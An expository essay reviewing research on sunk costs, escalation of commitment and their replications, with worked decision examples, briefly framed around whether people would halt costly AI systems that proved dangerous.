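# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in crisis decisions, and what they imply for halting AI

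## Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and the decision to stop

A familiar example of escalation of commitment is the old car that breaks down again soon after an expensive repair. The owner could sell it for scrap and put the money toward another car, but that would make the repair pointless, so the owner pays for another. Sleesman, in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, lists the run-down car alongside bad relationships and failing corporate strategies. The studies he reviewed range from government agencies that kept funding weak programs to climbers on Mount Everest in bad weather.

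A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered, such as the price of a past repair. The *sunk-cost effect* occurs when past spending makes people more willing to continue, even though the future costs and benefits are the same. *Escalation of commitment* is a broader term for continuing or increasing investment, for any reason, in a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

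The words "held equal" matter in the definition of the sunk-cost effect, as a story about a snowstorm shows. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. A blizzard begins. The winner decides to stay home, but the friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12. Both men face the same cold and the same game, and the $12 is gone whether the friend goes or stays, so if the money makes the difference, that is the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer adapted the story from the economist Richard Thaler, who recalls its origin in an article for Chicago Booth, a business school. He and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo, a snowstorm kept them at home, and the friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price.

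Research on escalation began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students role-played an investment decision. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one mixed and one failed attempt to repeat the study. Thaler (1980) brought sunk costs into the economics of consumer choice, and Arkes and Blumer (1985) followed with a series of experiments. The subject bears on artificial intelligence because developers have put very large sums into models and data centers. If those systems turned out to be dangerous, halting them would leave part of that money without a return, and the people deciding might well be the people who had spent it.

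### Escalation without the sunk-cost effect

In November 1981, the US Congress was about to review funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project. Senator Denton argued that ending a project on which $1.1 billion had already been spent would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Taken at face value, his argument is an example of the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, concede in a footnote that the canal's supporters may have had other motives, but add that the senators evidently thought the sunk-cost argument would be the most persuasive one to make in public. People's public defense of a project is therefore weak evidence of why they persist with it.

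Several other causes can produce the same persistence. Kelly and Milkman, in their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, write that near the end of a project, finishing can replace the original purpose as the goal, and people pursue it even when a more profitable alternative is open. They add that there is evidence linking nearness to completion with escalation independently of sunk costs. Boehne and Paese (2000) note the consistent finding that the amount already spent also affects decisions about whether to keep investing in a project. In ordinary projects, spending and nearness to completion rise together, so an observer who sees a company press on with a nearly finished building cannot tell which is the cause.

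Reputation is another cause of escalation. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia and colleagues, 1989) presents a mathematical model in which a manager always switches to the better course when everyone has the same information. When only the manager has the bad news, switching can damage his reputation, and under some conditions he carries on even though he understands sunk costs. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation of how people recommit resources over time, which produces apparent escalation without any decision error.

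Writers disagree on whether escalation is a mistake by definition. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise. Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, call escalation irrational by definition, but a paragraph later they write that it is not necessarily irrational and that one has to look at the reasons for it. A neutral definition is more useful for studying real decisions, because a researcher can see that a government kept paying for a canal after bad news without having the figures needed to judge whether it was wrong to do so.

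### The forward-looking rule

Those figures all concern the future. The *forward-looking rule* is to choose the option with the best expected future result, ignoring what is already spent. For a project under way it takes this form:

> Continue only if *B* − *C* > *A*

*B* is the expected future benefit of continuing the project, *C* is the expected future cost of continuing it, and *A* is the value of stopping. *A* includes the *salvage value*, which is what an asset is worth in its best other use after the project stops, minus any cost of stopping. Amounts due in later years are discounted because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today.

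An old and fairly uncontroversial rule in corporate finance is to abandon a project once its abandonment value exceeds the discounted value of the cash it should still bring in. *A Note on Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1970) quotes this rule from Robichek and Van Horne. *An abandonment decision model* (Jarrett, 1973) starts from the same comparison, names the firm's liquidation price as one source of abandonment value, and adds uncertainty about the future. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) draws attention to costs that arise only if a project is stopped, which people who talk about "cutting losses" tend to forget.

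The amounts in this example are invented and are all present values. A company planned to spend $800 million on a plant that it expected to earn an operating surplus of $1,000 million over its life. After the company has spent $400 million, the price of the product falls, and the expected surplus drops to $420 million. Finishing the plant would cost another $400 million. If the company stops, it can get $60 million by selling the turbines it has bought, but it must pay $10 million to cancel a steel order and $15 million to clear the site.

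| Item, in $ million | If the company finishes | If the company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Already paid out | −400 | −400 |
| Remaining construction, including the steel | −400 | 0 |
| Operating surplus | +420 | 0 |
| Sale of the turbines | 0 | +60 |
| Cancellation fee for the steel | 0 | −10 |
| Clearing the site | 0 | −15 |
| **Total with past spending** | **−380** | **−365** |
| **Total without past spending** | **+20** | **+35** |

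Stopping is better by $15 million whether or not one counts the $400 million, because that sum appears in both columns and cancels. Every other line differs between the columns and has to be counted. The salvage value makes stopping the better choice here. Finishing would bring in $20 million more than it costs from now on, so a manager who looked only at that figure would go ahead.

The rule can favor finishing a project that loses money overall. If the expected surplus had fallen only to $600 million, finishing the plant would be worth $200 million from this point, against $35 million for stopping. The plant would still lose $200 million overall, since it would cost $800 million and earn $600 million, but finishing it would be right and would not be throwing good money after bad.

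The table doesn't show how continued construction can change the decision. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed, so that by the time of any challenge there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". They treat this reasoning as irrational, and it is if the concrete counts because somebody paid for it. But construction also lowers the cost of finishing, which the rule does include. Suppose the company in the example puts off its decision while the builders do another $16 million of planned work. The remaining cost falls to $384 million, so finishing is now worth $36 million. Stopping is still worth $35 million if the salvage and closing figures haven't changed, so the rule now favors finishing. The company is $15 million worse off than if it had stopped at once, but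 continuing from this point would not be a mistake. The executive's plan could therefore work even against opponents who ignored sunk costs.

### Which costs are really sunk

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, defines sunk costs as costs that have already been incurred and cannot be changed. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people call any large sum put into a project "sunk". Officials must leave sunk costs out when they judge a proposal, but they must still consider other uses for what they have already bought, including selling it.

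Only part of the $400 million in the example is a sunk cost in the strict sense. Suppose the turbines cost $90 million and could be resold for $60 million. That $60 million is *spent but recoverable*. The company gets it back by stopping and gives it up by finishing, so it is a real cost of finishing. The other $340 million is *spent and unrecoverable*, and therefore sunk. It consists of design, permits, foundations and the $30 million the turbines have lost in value. If the market for used turbines collapsed, the whole purchase price would be sunk, and the case for finishing would become stronger.

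The steel order is a cost that is *committed but still avoidable*, which a manager might easily mistake for a sunk cost. The company has signed a contract for $50 million of steel and has paid nothing yet. If it stops, it pays the $10 million fee and keeps $40 million. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) likewise treats a cost as sunk if the commitment came before the appraisal and is also irrevocable. Signing the contract therefore made only $10 million effectively sunk. The company has not paid that amount yet, but it will pay at least that much whatever it does.

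Past spending can also carry information. If a project has used up its budget without finishing, its owner has learned something about how hard the work is. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes McAfee and colleagues on how this can make it rational to respond to past investment, partly through *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The rule still holds, because what the owner learns changes the estimates of *B* and *C*, while the money already spent does not count.

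### From two options to three

In an escalation situation, someone has invested in a course of action, the results are disappointing, and they can either continue or withdraw. Kelly and Milkman count time, labor and emotional energy as investments, as well as money, and give the examples of an underperforming employee and a troubled marriage. The bad news is rarely conclusive, and the choice comes up more than once. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, stresses that such decisions concern the fate of a whole course of action, and that investing more can often recover the losses from a setback, which keeps the cycle going.

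Decision-makers usually have options besides continuing and withdrawing. Jackson and colleagues point out that investing nothing more in a project differs psychologically from abandoning it. Someone who withholds new money can still believe that the project will survive and may deserve funds later, while someone who abandons it gives up that hope. In their experiment, 110 undergraduates played a vice president in charge of a failing radar project. At each of up to four follow-up decisions, they could abandon it or authorize more money. The estimated probability of continuing fell from about 0.98 at the first follow-up to 0.68 at the fourth, and those who continued also became less willing to invest. Continuing with less money was thus a common response to repeated bad news. The evidence is modest because the participants were students with none of their own money at stake, and because they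 could not continue the project without spending more. The least they could authorize at the first follow-up was $3 million.

In an emergency, the middle option becomes more prominent and the decision also involves possible harm. For AI, a *mild measure* is a step that lowers risk while the system or program keeps running, such as restricting access or pausing one activity. A *full halt* means stopping the training and operation of the AI systems concerned, temporarily or permanently. The forward-looking rule also applies here. Decision-makers compare the expected future results of continuing, the mild measure and the full halt, including the expected harm of each, and choose the best option.

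A second hypothetical plant is running and should earn another $300 million. Closing it would bring in $35 million. Engineers then find a fault that could cause an explosion doing $2 billion of harm. Running the plant at lower pressure would cost $30 million and halve the chance of an explosion, while closing it would eliminate that risk.

| Expected future result, in $ million | 10% chance of explosion | 30% chance of explosion | 30% chance, owner pays a fifth of the harm |
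|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −300 | 180 |
| Mild measure (lower pressure) | 170 | −30 | 210 |
| Full halt (closure) | 35 | 35 | 35 |

At a 10 percent chance of explosion, the mild measure is the right choice, and choosing it isn't evasive. At 30 percent it is still $270 million better than carrying on, but closure is better still. Comparing the mild measure only with carrying on is dangerous because, on these figures, it is the better of the two at any chance of explosion above 3 percent, even though closure becomes the best option at about 23.5 percent.

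In the last column, the chance of an explosion is again 30 percent, but four-fifths of the harm would fall on other people. An owner acting in the company's interest lowers the pressure and keeps the plant open, although closing it would be better for everyone taken together. These calculations do not include what the plant cost to build, so the sunk-cost effect does not explain the owner's choice. To detect that effect, one would have to change the amount already spent, keep every figure in the table the same, and see whether the choice changed.

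## How money already spent affects the decision to continue

Arkes and Blumer used a story about an airline company to try to test whether money already spent affects the decision to continue. In one version, the reader is the company's president and has put $10 million into a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish. In the other version, the rival plane is already on sale, the company has not begun work, and an employee suggests spending the last $1 million of research money on a plane that evades radar. Only 10 of 60 students (17 percent) agreed.

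That gap of 68 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but past spending isn't the only difference between the versions. A million dollars buys the last tenth of a $10 million aircraft in one and an entire $1 million aircraft in the other. To address this, Arkes and Blumer asked students about spending $10 million on a new plane instead. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. The finished planes now matched, but these students had to approve ten times as much new spending as those who were finishing a plane. No version of this story can match both the finished plane and the new spending, because a $10 million plane that needs only $1 million more must already be mostly built.

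Finishing the plane may not be a mistake. In a separate experiment, students estimated its chance of financial success at 41 percent on average if they had already invested and 34 percent if they had not. Arkes and Blumer regard the higher figure as inflated, but they could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from the decision to continue. Still, someone who believes the chance is 41 percent, and who gets nothing for stopping, should spend the last million if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million, which is a modest amount to hope for from a $10 million plane.

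The theater experiment is cleaner and showed a much smaller effect. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater to pay the full $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six who were buying as couples and used color-coded stubs to count the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not significant.

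This is thin evidence for such a well-known result. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, and neither first-half comparison would be significant at the usual 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Also, if the amount paid drives attendance, a $7 discount should have reduced attendance more than a $2 discount, but it didn't.

A third well-known question has a bigger problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then discovered that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer tested whether personal involvement matters with a later version in which a radio station offers either trip as a prize. The students had paid for neither trip, but 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 one. A simpler explanation is that many people take a higher price as a sign of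 a better trip, even when the question says they would enjoy the other one more. The original result was also unstable. When Arkes and Blumer gave the first version to 181 more students to see whether economics courses help, the courses made no difference, and only 61 students (34%) chose Michigan.

The plane and the theater tickets also involve different kinds of decisions. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) distinguish *utilization decisions*, such as whether to use a ticket, from *progress decisions*, such as whether to spend more on an unfinished plane. They found that the sunk-cost effect weakens with time in utilization decisions, which fits the theater attendance figures, and that older adults are less prone to it than younger ones.

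### Why a loss makes the next gamble attractive

Thaler explained the effect with *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, not by their total wealth afterward. A curve called the *value function* shows how good or bad each gain or loss feels. It is steeper for losses than for gains, and it flattens as either grows. A first loss of $50 therefore hurts more than losing another $50 after losing $100.

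In a made-up formula with this shape, a gain of *x* thousand dollars has a value of √*x*, and a loss of the same size has a value of −2√*x*. Suppose an investor has spent $100,000 on a prototype that nobody wants and that has no salvage value. She can spend another $50,000 to adapt it for a customer, with a 30 percent chance of a $150,000 contract and a 70 percent chance of nothing. The $50,000 brings back $45,000 on average, so the forward-looking rule is to stop.

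| Value to the investor | From a fresh start | Already down $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or never begin | 0 | −20.0 |
| Invest and succeed (30%) | +10.0 | 0 |
| Invest and fail (70%) | −14.1 | −24.5 |
| **Investing, weighted by the chances** | **−6.9** | **−17.1** |

The investor turns the gamble down when she starts fresh, because she values it at −6.9 and declining at 0. Once she is $100,000 down, she takes it, because she values it at −17.1 and stopping at −20. The possible future gains and losses are the same in both cases, but now success would bring her back to exactly zero, while failure would add a loss on the flat part of the curve, where it feels small.

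With this formula she would need a 59 percent chance of success to begin but only an 18 percent chance to continue. Under the forward-looking rule, she would need 33 percent in both cases, so she is too cautious before the loss as well as too bold after it. When researchers compare people who are continuing with people who are starting, as in the airline story, some of the gap may therefore come from excessive caution in the second group.

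The result depends on where she puts the reference point. If she had accepted the $100,000 as gone, she would be back in the left-hand column and would decline. In Thaler's terms, people keep separate *mental accounts*, each with its own running balance. As Li and Feldman (2025) summarize the idea in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, the sunk-cost effect arises when people assign a decision to an account that is already negative. Thaler also expected earlier losses to have little or no effect on people's willingness to take risks unless the gamble offers a chance to break even. This fits an old racetrack finding, mentioned by Arkes and Blumer, that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind.

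The same curve explains why the friend who paid $12 for his ticket goes out in the blizzard, even though he isn't gambling. Suppose that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $36, which the formula (now in single dollars) values at −12, and that the game is worth exactly +12. The man with the free ticket is then indifferent between going and staying home. His friend counts the ticket and the snow together as a loss of $48, worth −13.9, so going to the game leaves him at −1.9. Staying home leaves him at −6.9, the value of the lost $12, so he goes. The snow is just as unpleasant for him, but it lowers his total by only about 7 because it adds to an existing loss.

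Li and Feldman tested this prediction in a large replication project, with roughly 500 Americans answering each question, and found that paying for the tickets did make people more inclined to go. They found no support for another of Thaler's predictions, that someone who has paid for a tennis club membership will keep playing through the pain of tennis elbow. Their results were mixed for his claim that people keep trying to wear expensive shoes that hurt, and keep them longer before throwing them out.

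Prospect theory offers another reason why people continue. They give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, so a sure loss feels worse than its size would suggest. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance, however small, of avoiding it.

### Reluctance to waste

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behavior without explaining why people find a sure loss so hard to accept. They proposed that people continue because stopping means admitting they wasted the money. In one of their questions, a person has heated two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and must throw one away. Of 89 students, 66 correctly had no preference, but 21 of the other 23 would eat the $5 dinner.

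A question about a printing company helps more in telling the explanations apart, because here the wish not to waste money leads people to spend less. The owner has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a press for $10,000 that is 50 percent faster than the owner's current press and costs half as much to run. Among students told that the owner had bought trucks, 49 of 64 (77 percent) would buy the competitor's press, compared with 43 of 81 (53 percent) among those told that the owner had bought a press. A taste for risk after a loss doesn't easily explain turning down a bargain. But buying the second press would make the first look wasted, and one student who declined wrote of already having a good new press that had cost a lot.

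Arkes followed this up in 1996 with 55 participants, using a scenario about a company that has spent $40,000 developing a tent. The work is 90 percent complete when a competitor brings out a lighter and cheaper tent. The company can finish the project or sell what it has for $5,000. When the buyer wanted the material as scrap, 88 percent chose to finish. When the buyer was a roofer who could put the material to use, 66 percent did. The sale price, and therefore the salvage value in the forward-looking rule, is the same in both versions, which differ only in whether the material seems to go to waste.

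*Revisiting the psychology of waste* is a registered replication of this work, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before anyone collected data. With 659 Americans and the dollar amounts doubled for inflation, 70 percent chose to finish when the alternative was scrap and 60 percent when it was the roofer. The difference is real but less than half the original size. Participants also rated how wasteful it would be to abandon the tent, on a scale from 0 to 6, giving 4.33 for scrap and 4.06 for the roofer. Since the roofer hardly reduced the sense of waste, we cannot learn from the experiment how many people would finish if stopping wasted nothing.

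The replication did not reproduce the result of another of Arkes's questions. In this scenario, participants decide whether to buy the new version of a tax program after the one they bought last year has become useless. In the original, 38 percent bought it when they could trade in the old program for a rebate, and 12 percent bought it when they could not, although the final price was the same. In the replication, the figures were 65 and 61 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in this scenario rated getting value for money as their main reason and waste as one of the least important.

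Other people's losses can have the same effect. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments, with 6,076 participants in total, in which people changed their choices because of costs someone else had borne. A wish to recover losses doesn't easily explain this, since the person choosing has lost nothing, but a dislike of waste could. Arkes and Blumer had found a similar effect when they told the aircraft story about "Acme Airlines" instead of "you". Of 58 students, 37 said Acme should finish its plane, while only 2 of another 37 said it should start one. The share willing to finish was higher when the story made the student president, but most of the gap between finishing and starting remained in the Acme version. Whether people persist more with decisions they made themselves is a separate question.

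### Nearness to completion

The explanations based on waste and on losses both concern what has already happened. The rival explanation is that people want to finish what is nearly finished. This is a serious alternative for the aircraft story because only the version with past spending includes the detail that the work is 90 percent complete.

In 2001 the marketing researcher Dilip Soman designed a question that varies past spending while keeping the remaining work the same. Participants imagined being a student inventor who could enter either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump in a competition. Both designs needed the same further resources to complete, but last year's winner had also built a rocket engine, which made another one less likely to win. Some participants read that they had already put substantial money or time into the rocket engine, and others read that they had put nothing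 into either design.

*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a registered replication of this experiment with 821 Americans. Among participants who had spent money on the rocket engine, 31 percent chose to continue with it, compared with 11 percent of those who had spent nothing. When the investment was time, the figures were 34.5 and 7 percent. The remaining work can't explain these differences, since it was the same for both designs. But participants could still have felt closer to finishing a project already under way than one not yet begun, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of past investment from that of feeling close to completion.

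Experiments with real waiting give a better separation. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) compared mice, rats and people on versions of the same task. The animals go around a circuit of four feeding sites, and the people click through four galleries of short videos. At each stop the subject learns how long the wait will be, from 1 to 30 seconds, and can accept it or move on. A subject who accepts can still quit during the countdown. The session has a time limit, so waiting leaves less time for other rewards.

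Mice, rats and people waiting for a reward were more likely to stay the longer they had already waited, even when the time remaining was the same. For example, with 10 seconds left, a subject would be more likely to stay after 15 seconds of a 25-second wait it had accepted than after 5 seconds of a 15-second wait it had accepted for the same reward. Subjects were also more likely to stay when less time remained, and the two influences interacted. On this evidence, neither time spent nor time remaining explains persistence on its own.

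The effect appeared mostly in bad deals. Redish and colleagues used each subject's choices to work out the longest wait it would normally accept for each reward. Time already spent kept subjects waiting mainly while the remaining delay exceeded that limit, and the effect disappeared once the delay fell below it. (In one of the human data sets, the difference between bad and good deals was not significant.) So the time spent mattered mostly when a subject had accepted something it would usually refuse and could still undo the mistake. A company that has approved a project it would now reject is in much the same position.

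Ott and colleagues have objected that selection biases the comparison. Subjects that accept a 25-second wait probably want the reward more, on average, than subjects that accept a 15-second wait. With 10 seconds left, those that accepted the longer wait would therefore stay longer even if they ignored the time already spent. Ott and colleagues built a simulation in which this happens. Redish and colleagues reran it with a subject that accepts every offer, which reduces the bias, and the apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong. They attribute the effect to the simulation's rule for quitting, which takes account of the time spent. This is a good answer to the simulation, but it leaves open how much selection contributes in real animals and people. Redish and colleagues claim only that selection isn't the sole cause.

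### How large the effect is

When researchers have repeated the classic questions with larger samples, the effects have mostly shrunk. The table gives the gap between the two groups' answers in percentage points. The later figures for the plane come from *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025), which put Arkes and Blumer's questions to 198 people online. In that sample, 79 percent would finish the plane, and 37 percent said yes to the version with the employee's suggestion.

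| Answers compared | Original gap | Later gap | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the plane or starting one | 68 | 42 | Białek and Biesiada |
| Rocket engine, with or without money spent | 31 | 20 | Petrov and colleagues |
| Rocket engine, with or without time spent | 1 | 27 | Petrov and colleagues |
| Finishing the tent, with scrap or the roofer as the alternative | 23 | 10 | *Revisiting the psychology of waste* |
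| New tax program, with or without a rebate | 26 | 5 | *Revisiting the psychology of waste* |

The rocket engine scenario gives the best estimate of how past spending affects a progress decision, because the cost of finishing is the same for every participant. Past spending changed the choice of roughly 20 to 27 people in every hundred, which is a substantial effect. Still, about two-thirds of the people who had already invested in the rocket engine dropped it and took the other project.

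Only the effect for time grew. Soman had concluded that people ignore time they have already spent because they are not used to keeping accounts of it. In another of his questions, which Petrov and colleagues also repeated, the participant has tickets to the theater and a rock concert on the same evening and would prefer the concert. The theater was the choice of 48 percent when its ticket had cost more money, but of only 13 percent when it had taken more hours of work. Time spent therefore affected choices less than money spent in the ticket question, but about as much in the rocket engine question, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Soman had also reported that teaching people to think of time in economic terms made the effect return. Petrov and colleagues, who used a short reading passage instead of a class, found no sign of this.

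Białek and Biesiada raise a separate doubt about whether these questions all measure the same thing. If some people are generally prone to the sunk-cost effect, those who finish the plane should also tend to choose the ski trip to Michigan, but the correlation between the two answers was about zero. Across seven of Arkes and Blumer's questions, the reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1 and should be at least 0.7, was 0.57. In a second experiment with twelve scenarios, it was below 0.2. One of the seven questions, the suggestion to Acme's management, involves no past spending, so the scale was not a pure measure of the effect. The low scores do not invalidate the group differences in the table, but they undermine any attempt to predict from one decision how the same person will behave in another.

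Every figure in the table comes from people imagining a decision, with none of their own money at stake. When the money is real, the evidence is sparse and inconsistent. Białek and Biesiada cite work by Negrini and colleagues in which the effect reversed, and people who had spent more were less willing to continue. Petrov and colleagues list an experiment by Friedman and colleagues (2007) among those that failed to find an effect of money spent. The studies of the 54 theatergoers and the foraging tasks did find an effect, but the stakes were a few plays and a few seconds. For anything larger, researchers have to rely on company records, where past spending was not assigned at random. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes one such study, by Guenzel, who found that sunk costs affect whether firms sell off businesses they have acquired.

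## Whether people persist more with their own decisions

In Arkes and Blumer's study, students were more willing to finish the plane when they imagined being president of the airline than when the project belonged to another company, Acme. So being in charge of a project seems to make people more likely to persist, beyond the effect of sunk costs. Staw had tested a version of this idea nine years earlier.

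### Staw's experiment

The 240 students played a financial officer in a company with falling earnings. The company had $10 million in extra development money for one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that another officer had already chosen it. All of them then saw the results for the next five years. In the version with good results, the division that got the money had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the version with bad results, it was the other way around. The students then had another $20 million to split between the divisions as they liked. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

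Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) compare Staw's results with their own in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw's students gave more to the division chosen earlier if they had chosen it themselves, and more after bad results than after good ones. Bad results raised the amount most among students who had made the choice themselves. This last pattern is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Staw's argument depends on this interaction, although it was the smallest of the three effects and explained only about 2 percent of the variation that the other factors left over.

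Giving more to a struggling division isn't necessarily a mistake in this task. Development money may do more good where there is a problem to fix, and past profits are a poor guide to what the next dollar will earn. But these reasons apply equally to a student who inherited the choice and sees the same figures. A student who picked the failing division also has a need for *self-justification*, which means persisting in order to show oneself or others that the earlier decision was right. By paying for a recovery, he can still hope to be proved right. Students who picked a successful division or inherited a failing one have no bad decision of their own to defend. Jackson and colleagues trace the need for self-justification to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of believing that one chose well while watching the choice fail.

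### What happened when others repeated it

Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 400 American adults and registered their plan before collecting data. The table shows how much of the $20 million the participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Average amount, in $ million | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
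| After good results | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| After bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |
| Change after bad results | −3.08 | −2.03 | |

People again favored their own choices, by about $2 million on average. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations, nearly as large as Staw's 0.49. But contrary to Staw's finding, people gave less after a failure, whether or not they had made the original choice. Those who had made it cut back more, though from a higher level, and gave their own failing division 42 percent of the money and its rival 58 percent.

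If people persist in order to justify themselves, having made the original choice should matter more after a failure than after a success. Here it mattered somewhat less, although that difference could easily be chance (p = .273). Based on the published averages, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the extra effect of having made the choice after a failure is −$2.9 million to +$0.8 million, so a small effect in the direction Staw found is still possible. An effect as large as his is unlikely, because a study of this size would have detected it nearly nine times in ten.

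Dhanda and colleagues still count their result as support for self-justification, but that is hard to accept because the people who gave the most to their own choice were those whose choice had succeeded. The evidence that people favor their own choices is also weaker for failing divisions alone than the overall figure suggests. The gap for those divisions is $1.42 million, about twice its standard error. It would just pass the usual significance test by itself, but not the stricter one they used to compare pairs of groups.

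Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) had less success with a Polish version. Among 365 participants, they found no effect of having made the first choice (p = .828) and no interaction (p = .704). Participants gave more money to the product that was doing better. Low motivation doesn't seem to be the reason, since only 40 participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally, and excluding them barely changed the results.

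Białek and colleagues may have got their result because they left out a step from Staw's study, in which the students who made the first choice wrote a brief justification of it. Defending a decision in writing may be part of what makes people persist with it, and executives do this whenever they write a funding request. Nobody has tested whether the missing step explains the Polish result.

Białek and colleagues describe the preference for the successful product as consistent with Staw, but Dhanda and colleagues say Staw found the reverse. Staw's abstract fits the second reading, since it warns that bad consequences may lead people to commit more. The two replications therefore agree with each other about the effect of failure and contradict Staw. They disagree about the effect of responsibility, as older studies do. According to Białek and colleagues, earlier researchers found escalation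 in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

In another experiment, which repeated work by Wong and Kwong (2007), Dhanda and colleagues asked 568 Americans to imagine waiting for a bus with a $10 bet that it would come soon. Participants had either placed the bet themselves or taken it over from a friend, and this made no detectable difference to their willingness to continue (p = .39). Among participants who would find out either way whether the bus came, those who had placed the bet expected more regret both if they withdrew and the bus then arrived (5.50 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 4.70) and if they continued and it didn't arrive (7.32 against 6.10). The increase in both cases may explain why responsibility for the bet didn't push people toward either choice.

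### Choosing an option because one likes it

People might favor their own choices for a simpler reason. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose an option usually liked it better to begin with, while some of those assigned the same option would have chosen the other one.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the whole effect. Suppose half the participants prefer consumer products and half prefer industrial products. Each gives $12 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other, whatever the results and whoever made the first choice. Participants who made the first choice all picked their favorite, so they give the chosen division $12 million. For those who inherited a choice, the chosen division is their favorite only half the time, so they give it $10 million on average. The $2 million gap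 is about what Dhanda and colleagues found, although nobody in the example is trying to justify an earlier choice. The gap is also the same after good and bad results, so there is no interaction between the results and who made the first choice.

In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had chosen an option liked it more than people who had been given it, and that people who liked it more reinvested more and persisted longer. Once the researchers accounted for preference, responsibility for the choice had no further effect. People who had been given an option they preferred persisted about as much as people who had chosen it.

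A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues casts some doubt on this account. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) reports that the meta-analysis found only a small effect of preference, which Sleesman and colleagues judged too weak to explain the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which participants really made the first decision with studies that merely told them they had made it. Participants can pick their favorite only in the first kind, so if preference were the cause, those studies should show more escalation, but they did not. Doerflinger and colleagues note that this result is equally a problem for the responsibility account, since people should feel more responsible for a decision they really made.

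Another difficulty is that people may come to like an option because they chose it. If so, liking is part of how self-justification works, and a researcher who adjusts for liking removes part of the effect under study. To separate this liking from what people felt beforehand, researchers have to measure preferences before anyone chooses.

Neither account by itself explains how people hold on to a favorable view when the results are bad. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, found that people responsible for the first decision evaluated information in a way that favored reinvesting, although their search for it was not one-sided. The biased evaluation accounted for part of the effect of responsibility. Giving these people more evidence may therefore help less than one would hope.

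### Card games played for money

Few experiments on responsibility have involved real money. In one, by Kirby and Davis, participants who had chosen a strategy for solving anagrams invested more in continuing with it. But the experimenters only pretended that profits would earn more raffle tickets, and they gave everyone the same false feedback.

Doerflinger and colleagues avoided these problems with a game based on Texas hold'em poker, played against a computer. Players either bet points to reveal another shared card or quit and kept the points they had not yet bet. Their total determined a cash bonus of at most about 8 euros. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. In half of the rounds, the computer had already made the opening bets for them at random. At the same chance of losing, players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's, and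 the gap was larger when they would probably lose. Players may have simply distrusted the random bets, so the second experiment added a competent adviser.

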